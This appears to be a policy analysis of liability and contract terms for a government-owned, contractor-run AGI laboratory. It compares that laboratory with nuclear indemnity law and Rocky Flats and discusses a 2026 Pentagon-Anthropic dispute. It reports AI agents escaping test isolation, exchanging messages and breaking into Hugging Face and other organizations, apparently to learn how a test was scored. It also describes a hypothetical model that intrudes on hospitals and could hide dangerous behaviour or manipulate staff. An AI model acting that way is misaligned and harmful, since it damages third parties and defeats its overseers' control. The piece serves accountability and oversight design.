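In 1988 Congress made the indemnity mandatory and raised it from $500 million to $9.43 billion. It also let the department fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. The maximum fine was originally $100,000 a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since more than doubled it. Under the original limit, an operator that left two violations uncorrected for 100 days could have owed $20 million.

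Congress exempted seven named organizations from these fines, and nonprofit educational institutions also didn't have to pay. Congress repealed both exemptions in 2005 but capped a nonprofit's fines at the fees it receives in a one-year contract period. The repeal didn't affect earlier contracts, which probably explains why the University of California paid nothing for the safety violations the department cited at Los Alamos in 2007.

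A nonprofit that earned $10 million a year could therefore owe at most $10 million, while a company running the same laboratory could owe more. The limit has some justification, since a university has no shareholders to absorb a fine and might have to take the money from teaching or research. But it protects the public least where the operator already has the smallest fee to lose.

### Rocky Flats

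Rocky Flats was a government-owned plant near Denver that made plutonium cores for nuclear weapons. Dow Chemical ran it from 1952 to 1975, and Rockwell International ran it from then until the end of 1989. Fires and leaking waste drums released plutonium, some of which reached neighboring land.

On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell sued the government that September, arguing it couldn't do the work the department wanted without breaking waste laws, and soon gave up the contract. In 1992 it pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although some grand jurors later said they had wanted to indict some.

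Thousands of neighboring landowners sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990, claiming that the plutonium had reduced the value of their property. In 2006 a jury awarded them about $554 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict in 2010 because the trial judge had not required enough proof of damage under the Price-Anderson Act. In 2015 the same court let the landowners rely on state nuisance law instead, and the companies settled for $375 million in May 2016. Rockwell's share was $243.75 million and Dow's was $131.25 million. Taxpayers covered both shares because the department had approved the settlement under its indemnity agreements.

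| Cost | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine, 1992 | $18.5 million | Rockwell |
| Judgment for false claims about environmental compliance, made to earn fees | About $4.2 million | Rockwell |
| Settlement with neighbors, 2016 | $375 million | Federal government |
| Cleanup, completed in 2005 | About $7 billion | Federal government |

Leaving aside the cleanup, Rockwell bore about 6% of these costs.

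### The arguments for and against indemnity

Brown (2021), writing for a group of the department's contractors, gives two reasons for the indemnity. A private company probably couldn't pay for a large nuclear accident, so it might go bankrupt and leave victims with nothing. Companies would also be reluctant to do nuclear work without the indemnity. The department reached much the same conclusion in its report to Congress. Both the contractors and the department have an interest in that conclusion, because the indemnity protects the contractors and the department needs them. But the first reason is hard to dispute for an operator that exists only to hold one contract.

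The main objection to indemnity is moral hazard, which also arises when the government reimburses an operator's costs. Suppose an extra safety test would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%, but would make the operator miss a deadline and lose a $5 million fee. The test reduces the expected damage by $30 million, so an operator that had to pay for all the damage would run it. An operator with full indemnity would keep the $5 million fee by skipping the test and pay nothing if an accident happened.

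Removing the indemnity wouldn't necessarily change that decision. If the operator had only $50 million in assets, it could lose no more than that in an accident, so the test would reduce its expected loss by only $750,000. It would still do better financially to skip the test. To make the operator take more care, the government would also have to make the parent companies liable or require the operator to buy insurance.

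Rocky Flats gives each side some support. The neighbors were paid, but only after 26 years, and both companies were large enough to have paid much of the settlement themselves. Rockwell's departure supports the claim that companies avoid work that exposes them to serious legal risk, since the indemnity didn't protect it from prosecution. On the other side, Rockwell committed crimes while the government was promising to cover nuclear claims against it. That doesn't prove the promise made Rockwell careless. The department was demanding production and had nowhere to send much of the waste, so an operator without indemnity might have broken the same laws.

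Congress seems to have taken the objection seriously, since the 1988 amendments added fines while greatly increasing the protection. But it exempted many of the organizations that ran the laboratories, and the department didn't issue its procedures for imposing the fines until 1993, too late to affect Rockwell's conduct at Rocky Flats. There is also no good comparison of safety before and after the change that separates the effect of the fines from the effects of closer inspection and the end of most weapons production.

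### Other protections for contractors

The Department of Energy's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* limits the department's standard nuclear indemnity to public liability for a nuclear incident, so contractors need separate protection against other risks.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows some agencies to indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work if this would help national defense. The contract defines the hazard, so it could name attacks by an AI model. The Department of Energy notes that it could use this law where the nuclear statute doesn't apply, but it doesn't have to. The standard clause also excludes losses caused by willful misconduct or bad faith by the contractor's senior managers, though the nuclear indemnity would cover those losses.

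The Department of Energy can also offer a weaker indemnity, the *General Contract Authority Indemnity*, in which it promises to pay claims if appropriated money is available, although its policy is to restrict such promises. Under its standard operating contracts, the department also reimburses operators for many liabilities to outsiders that insurance doesn't cover, much as it reimburses ordinary costs. An operator can lose this reimbursement if its managers acted in bad faith or failed to use prudent business judgment.

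The SAFETY Act of 2002 caps what victims of a terrorist attack can recover from a company whose antiterrorism product the Department of Homeland Security has approved, such as the maker of an airport scanner that failed to detect a bomb. The cap is the amount of insurance the department required the company to carry, and the government pays nothing. A model that watched computer networks for terrorist attacks might qualify, but a general-purpose model that wrote software probably wouldn't.

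### Contractors that followed orders

A contractor can sometimes defeat a lawsuit by showing that it did what the government told it to do. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), a company built dikes on the Missouri River under government orders and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable, because the government had lawfully authorized the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

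*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) applied similar reasoning to equipment. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The contract required it to open outward. The Court held that state law can't make a manufacturer liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about the dangers.

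The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted both defenses narrowly in 2026. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, a company that ran an immigration detention center had made detainees clean common areas without pay, and paid them $1 a day for other work. A trial judge found that the government hadn't directed the company in its contract to adopt these policies, so *Yearsley* didn't protect it. The Court held in February that the company couldn't appeal this finding before trial, because *Yearsley* gives contractors a defense to liability but no right to avoid trial. The ruling makes it harder for a contractor to delay a victim's jury trial for years.

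The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026) concerned a suicide bombing at an American air base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him poorly, let him borrow tools he used to make the bomb, and lost track of him for nearly an hour. An appeals court had barred an injured soldier's lawsuit because it arose from combat activities under military command.

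The Supreme Court revived the suit 6–3 in April, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue. The soldier must still prove his case. The majority repeated an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool. If the unit lacks a safety feature that state law requires, the manufacturer can't blame the government, because the manufacturer could have complied with both the contract and state law.

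Justice Alito's dissent warned that Fluor would try to blame the military, which had approved the bomber despite knowing about his past Taliban involvement. The trial could then expose sensitive documents and require officers to defend wartime decisions. An AGI operator could make a similar argument about a classified model. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists ways Congress could respond, including passing a law to block such suits. Congress has already protected contractors that carried out atomic weapons tests.

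### Why victims may be unable to sue the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court said the test was whether the government supervised the contractor's day-to-day operations. Paying for the work and requiring the contractor to follow federal rules wasn't enough. Under a typical operating contract, the operator runs the laboratory from day to day, so the government usually isn't liable for the operator's negligence.

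Victims could argue instead that federal officials were themselves negligent, perhaps by cutting back inspections. But the government keeps its immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment, and deciding how to use a limited number of inspectors probably qualifies. The agency may therefore share the blame for an accident without owing the victims anything.

### The hospital group's claim

Suppose the break-in by the hypothetical AGI laboratory's model costs the hospitals and patients $800 million, and the operating company has $150 million in assets.

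| Way to get compensation | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Sue the government for the operator's negligence | The operator is an independent contractor | Fails |
| Sue the government for cutting inspections | Officials may use their judgment | Probably fails |
| Sue the operator | Victims must prove negligence | Good chance of winning |
| Use the nuclear indemnity | No nuclear material caused the harm | Fails |
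| Use an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 | The department must have agreed to it | Works only if the contract includes it |
| Have the department reimburse the operator | Available funds and the managers' conduct | Uncertain |
| Collect from the operator alone | It has too little money | Pays at most 19% |

The operator's best defense would be that the department had told it to automate half of the laboratory's software work within a year. But the department didn't tell it to give the model internet access, so the case is closer to the air conditioner in *Boyle* than to the dikes in *Yearsley*. The operator had also rated two earlier break-in attempts as minor, which would help the victims prove negligence.

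The victims' claim is most likely to fail when they try to collect. The parent company may have guaranteed the operator's performance to the department, but the victims might have no right to enforce that guarantee. They would then depend on the department's willingness and ability to reimburse the operator. The department could refuse if it argued that the operator's managers had acted imprudently, so worse conduct by the operator could leave the victims with less.

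If the contract instead required an official to approve internet access, and the official approved the exact arrangement after the operator had described the risks, the operator could argue that it had followed a lawful instruction. The victims might then be unable to recover from either the operator or the government. A rule that clarifies who made a decision can therefore make it harder for people harmed by that decision to get compensation, unless Congress or the contract provides for them separately.

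The nuclear statute could apply to an AI accident if radioactive material escaped, for example because the model disabled the ventilation at one of the department's plutonium buildings. The act covers anyone who may be liable for nuclear harm, so the AI operator would probably receive the same protection as the airline in the 1957 example. The government would then pay the building's neighbors, but the hospital patients harmed by the same model might get nothing.

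### Proposals for AI indemnity

Some researchers want a liability system for AI that borrows from the one for nuclear power. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. Developers alone would be liable, up to a limit, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks and press developers to reduce them.

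Some losses might be too large for any insurer. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers against these losses for a fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. A developer could lower its fee by making its models safer, which answers the main objection to the free indemnity that nuclear contractors receive. But the fee would be only as accurate as the estimates, and nobody has data on AI catastrophes to check them against.

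Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes a nearly opposite approach. Weil would let courts award punitive damages well above the actual loss when a system caused limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe. This would give the developer a reason to prevent disasters too large for it to pay for afterwards. The Price-Anderson Act restricts punitive damages. Weil's approach depends on minor accidents happening first and on courts recognizing how much worse they could have been. The hospital break-in would be a good candidate for such damages, but a model that hid its dangerous behavior might not cause a minor accident first.

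Both approaches assume that the developer pays its own insurance premiums, fees or damages. At a contractor-run laboratory, the government might reimburse the operator for these as ordinary costs. The operator would then have little reason to change a model that had become more dangerous, even if its fee rose from $20 million to $60 million as a result. Either approach would work only if the contract made the operator pay some of these costs out of what it earns for running the laboratory.

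The Cotter Corporation sought indemnity under the nuclear act over radioactive waste it had bought from another private company for its own commercial use. A contractor of the Atomic Energy Commission had originally produced the waste, so Cotter argued that the government should cover its settlements and legal costs. The department replied that the connection to the original contract was too weak. The same dispute could arise if the government licensed a model from its AGI laboratory to a company that modified it, and the modified model caused harm. An AI indemnity would therefore also have to specify whether it covers models that other companies have licensed or modified.

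### Liability under the Genesis Mission agreements

The Department of Energy's sample agreement for companies in the Genesis Mission does the reverse of the Price-Anderson Act. In the version that pays by milestone, the company promises to indemnify the government for claims resulting from the project, including legal fees, except for liability that results from the direct fault or negligence of federal officials.

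The company's indemnity protects the government more than it protects victims. If a project's model harmed a hospital, the patients would still have to sue the company, and the indemnity would matter mainly if they also found a way to sue the government. The indemnity is also worth only as much as the company can pay. The company must tell the department if it or its parent is likely to go bankrupt, and the department may then review the agreement and add requirements. A warning might let the department stop risky work, but it wouldn't provide money to compensate victims.

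The agreement separately limits what the two sides can claim from each other if the department ends a project early. Neither can recover lost profits or other indirect losses, and the department never owes more for the termination than the amount due for the current milestone. These limits don't apply to claims by third parties.

The indemnity clause might not work if the department copied it into an operating contract for an AGI laboratory, because it excludes liability that the rules on allowable costs may cover. Under a contract that reimburses the operator's costs, the clause could exclude most claims from outsiders, and the government would still pay them.

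## How an AGI laboratory would differ, and which contract terms could help

An AGI laboratory could divide responsibility between owner and operator as a nuclear laboratory does, but its operator, product and pace of work would be different. Events in 2026 help show how much these differences matter. The Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over military uses of AI, and AI companies' models broke into outside systems during a series of tests.

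### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with versions of its model, Claude, for national security work. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department.

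On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. NNSA, which oversees the nuclear weapons program, soon followed the order by telling its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

In August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that once a model was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic couldn't see what users asked it, change it or shut it down. The company's two limits existed only in the contract. A four-page Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation,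 but the government later backed away from the claim that the company had secret access.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the law's sense, by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but that its motives didn't matter.

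The ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

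Government ownership would settle the original dispute, since officials would decide how to use their own model. It would also remove a check, because an operator that owned nothing would have little power to refuse a use it considered dangerous. The operator might hesitate to train the model to refuse harmful requests, in case a later administration called the refusals manipulation. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials raised a similar concern about private developers, telling the court that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation. An AGI contract should therefore state which safeguards officials have approved and who may remove them.

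### Models that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI didn't realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests.

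These tests show that a developer can lose track of what its models are doing. Because they measured hacking ability, they are not evidence of how often a model doing ordinary work would attack a stranger's computers.

In some of the 2026 incidents, a developer blamed an outside evaluation firm. The developer trains the model, while the evaluator may build the network meant to contain the model, so each can blame the other's mistake. The two contractors at Y-12 were in much the same position. An agency that owned the laboratory would have authority over both companies, as NNSA did at Y-12, but this would help only if the agency used that authority.

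OpenAI also delayed telling Australia about access to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. People affected by a break-in can't protect themselves if they don't know about it, and a foreign government can't send in GAO or subpoena the operator's records. If a contract required the operator to report only to its own agency, affected people and foreign governments would depend on that agency to warn them.

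### Five differences from a nuclear laboratory

**The operator would also sell AI.** An AI company could use what it learned at an AGI laboratory directly in its own products, which is not true of most work at a nuclear laboratory. If the laboratory's researchers found a way to cut the computing cost of training by 10%, a parent company spending $20 billion a year on training could save $2 billion a year, or 20 times the maximum fee in the invented case. The parent would therefore have a strong reason to steer the laboratory's research toward its own needs. Customers and outside researchers constantly test commercial models and might find a flaw that the laboratory's model shares. That is a modest benefit, but on balance this difference widens the accountability gap.

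**The operator may be richer and more expert than the agency.** The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The Department of Energy committed well below that amount to all its contracts in fiscal year 2023. A company with that much money can afford to lose a $100 million fee, but it can also afford to pay victims if the contract makes it liable.

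The difference in expertise is harder to correct. The Pentagon warned in its memo that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, but Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed model doesn't change, and the government didn't rebut it. The memo may have been an excuse more than a misunderstanding, since the judge found that the government was retaliating. Either way, a large department couldn't support its technical claims about a product it was already using. The difference in expertise therefore probably widens the accountability gap, unless the contract gives the government its own experts and makes the parent company financially liable.

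**The product can be copied.** A government copy narrows the accountability gap because officials can run and test the model without the operator. The Pentagon evaluated each new version of Claude before using it, and Anthropic did not perform or supervise the evaluation.

Being able to copy an AGI system makes its operator easier to check, but a thief could also make a copy, and nobody in the United States could then shut that copy down. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes from interviews and a workshop that AI companies face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. Government ownership could help with security, but it wouldn't make a stolen copy easier to recover.

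**Decisions would come in weeks.** Most checks on an operator take months or years, so this difference clearly widens the accountability gap. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. The company sued in March, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend its designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling came six months after the president's order. By then the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a model Anthropic hadn't announced when the dispute began. An annual fee decision at an AGI laboratory might concern models the operator had already replaced.

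**AI agents would do part of the work.** An agent can't lose a job, a fee or a contract, so only people and companies can bear the consequences of what it does, and they may be able to say truthfully that they never chose the action. For example, no OpenAI employee needed to decide that 700 agents should attack Hugging Face.

Agents do leave detailed records. METR published its findings about six weeks after the attack and suggested that the main motive was to learn how the test was scored. Investigators at Los Alamos, by contrast, never established who had moved two hard drives. Failures caused by agents may therefore be easier to explain, though they may also be harder to punish. A contract could partly correct that by making the operator answer for its agents' actions as it does for its employees'.

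### Terms that could go into the contract

No single contract term deals with all of these problems. The table lists eight terms, with the main gap each would address and its nearest precedent.

| Term | Gap it addresses | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for officials | Nobody clearly made a risky choice | Approvals required by Fermilab's clause on AI research |
| Resident federal evaluators | The agency relies on the operator's reports | Resident inspectors at commercial reactors |
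| A board that can stop training | The agency's own officials want to meet the deadline | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Government custody of weights and training methods | The agency can't continue without the operator | Claude models on Pentagon systems, for the weights |
| Separation from the commercial business | The parent company's interests conflict with the agency's | Companies created to run one national laboratory |
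| Official access to all records | Important facts stay with the operator or its parent | The department's right to inspect operators' records |
| Fee forfeiture | The operator loses little after a failure | The fee cut after the Los Alamos drum burst |
| Capped indemnity | Victims can't collect damages | The Price-Anderson Act |

**Reserved decisions.** A list of decisions reserved for government officials would be most useful where existing rules are unclear, such as on giving a model internet access or continuing a training run after a warning. It should also cover what happens if no official is available. A Pentagon official said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its limits. At a government laboratory, the operator would have to call officials, perhaps at night while a model was behaving strangely. The safest default is to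 give the model no new access until an official answers. The list could still fail if it became outdated or if officials approved whatever the operator sent them.

Resident evaluators, federal employees who worked at the laboratory and tested models during training, could tell the approving official whether the operator's account was sound. It would be hard to find these people and to stop the operator from hiring them away. The agency could use an outside firm instead, but the firm might not be independent. Gekker and colleagues list auditing protocols among the ten most important priorities in AI security. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. They may well be right, but an agency would need some experts of its own to judge their advice. The contract should also make one party responsible for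 isolating every test, so that the developer and evaluator can't blame each other for an escape.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to refuse large training runs and the internal use of new models. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. The board would review one before the main training run, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. In the invented case, the operator would have needed the board's permission before giving its model internet access.

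Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run immediately by contacting a designated colleague. The project would keep that colleague away from the model so that the model couldn't manipulate them. More senior people would have to approve longer pauses, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. At a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year, an hour's complete stoppage costs about $1.1 million. One hour-long false alarm a week would cost about $59 million a year, or 0.6% of the budget, which seems a reasonable price. Because the government reimburses the operator's costs, the operator might object less to stoppages than a private developer would, unless its fee depended on a deadline.

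The proposed board could refuse permission, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, whereas the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only recommend. But Hastings-Woodhouse assumes direct government control. At a contractor-run laboratory, the people who stopped the work would be the operator's employees, so the contract would have to protect them from retaliation.

The board's reviews could also be too slow. If the laboratory trained six models a year and the board spent two weeks on each model's four checkpoints, the board would be busy for 48 weeks and would delay each model by eight. It could become a bottleneck, or its members could start approving cases they hadn't read properly. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A president who feared losing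 a race with China might press the board to lower its standards, or leave its seats empty.

**Custody of weights and methods.** The agency could keep its own copies of the weights, code, training data and logs in a separate secure facility. If the operator refused to cooperate, the agency could then run the model itself or give the files to another contractor. But a second copy gives thieves a second target, and the agency would need to test regularly whether another team could use the files.

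**Separation from the commercial business.** The operator is usually a company set up to hold a single contract. The department could require this company to have its own staff and computers, and make its researchers wait a year before moving to the parent company. This would keep documents separate, but researchers would still remember what they had learned. Stricter rules might deter the people the laboratory most needs. The department could instead license the laboratory's methods to all qualified American developers on equal terms, which would remove the parent's advantage but spread dangerous methods more widely. A university-led operator would avoid most of this problem, though it might have less experience with large training runs.

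Officials should have access to the parent company's messages about the laboratory as well as the operator's own files. The operator should also have to report incidents by a fixed deadline, to the agency and to anyone whose systems its models entered.

The fee could support that duty. Suppose the operator has a $100 million fee and loses $10 million of it for a serious incident it reports within 24 hours, but all of it if it is caught concealing one. An operator that cared only about the fee would report whenever it thought the chance of discovery was above 10%. But disclosure might also drive away its parent company's customers, which could easily matter more than the fee. The penalty would also fail if the officials responsible for imposing it had approved the risky decision and wanted to avoid attention.

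**Capped indemnity.** The parent company could pay the first $1 billion of damage from an AI incident, and the government could pay further claims up to a fixed cap. In the invented case, the parent would pay the whole $800 million owed to the hospitals and patients, so it would have a good reason to run another safety test. The contract would have to stop the operator from billing the government for the parent's share. A company with strong bargaining power might insist on paying much less, and if the damage exceeded the cap, victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

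Resident evaluators probably deserve priority, because several of the other terms depend on them. Without someone who understands the work and doesn't answer to the operator, an official can't use a veto well, a board can't question a safety case, and an agency can't tell whether its files are complete.

### Direct government operation

Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that the government should build some AI systems with its own staff and infrastructure, so that national security doesn't depend on a few companies with interests of their own. The journalist Ezra Klein has proposed a government-developed "public option" that would compete with private models. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes the idea and says people are right to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI.

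Direct government operation would remove one link from the chain of principals and agents, along with the parent company's conflict of interest. The best argument against it, as in 1942, is that the government would have difficulty hiring.

Supporters of direct federal operation can fairly reply that an agency needs some AI experts anyway to supervise a contractor, and that Congress could pay them more. But running a laboratory might take 2,000 experts, compared with perhaps 100 to supervise one. Federal managers would also have reason to hide their own failures, and the agency would have no contractor to dismiss.

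### Regulated private development

The government could instead leave AGI to private companies and regulate them. A company would then pay for its own failed projects, and probably for more of the harm it caused. The regulator would have no deadline of its own to meet. At a contractor-run laboratory, by contrast, the agency may have to judge a failure it helped cause.

Critics can answer that competition pushes companies to take risks. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A single government project could set one standard without pressure from domestic rivals, though it might still race against other countries.

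Defenders of regulation can reply that a law could bind every American company, and that the government can help protect private laboratories without owning them. But a regulator would need the same scarce experts that an owner would, and would also depend on what companies told it. The disputes over Claude suggest that officials who lack a clear law for AI will use whatever powers they have, including export controls and procurement rules.

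### Government control as the danger

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, considers government control the main threat. He argues that public ownership of AI, or even a partial stake in AI companies, would let officials choose which firms succeed and influence what models output. He cites OECD findings that political interference in state-owned companies leads to "unclear lines of responsibility". He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open. He would rather rely on competition, general regulations and broad taxes.

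Thierer's examples mostly concern governments that own companies, whereas at a contractor-run laboratory the government would own only the site and its products. His argument about competition is weaker if private companies remain free to build rival models. But the OECD's finding closely resembles the accountability gap. Thierer also quotes the economist Alfred Kahn's warning that regulators come to identify the public's interest with that of the companies they rely on, and an agency with only one capable operator could easily do the same.

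The best reply to Thierer is that private control also concentrates power. If only two or three companies can afford to build AGI, their executives may face less scrutiny than elected officials. Thierer can answer that several companies at least check one another, and that a company outside the government can refuse an order. Anthropic's refusal partly supports him. The company kept its two limits, and one court found that the government had punished it illegally, but the Pentagon was still able to remove Claude from its systems and look for a supplier that would accept its terms.
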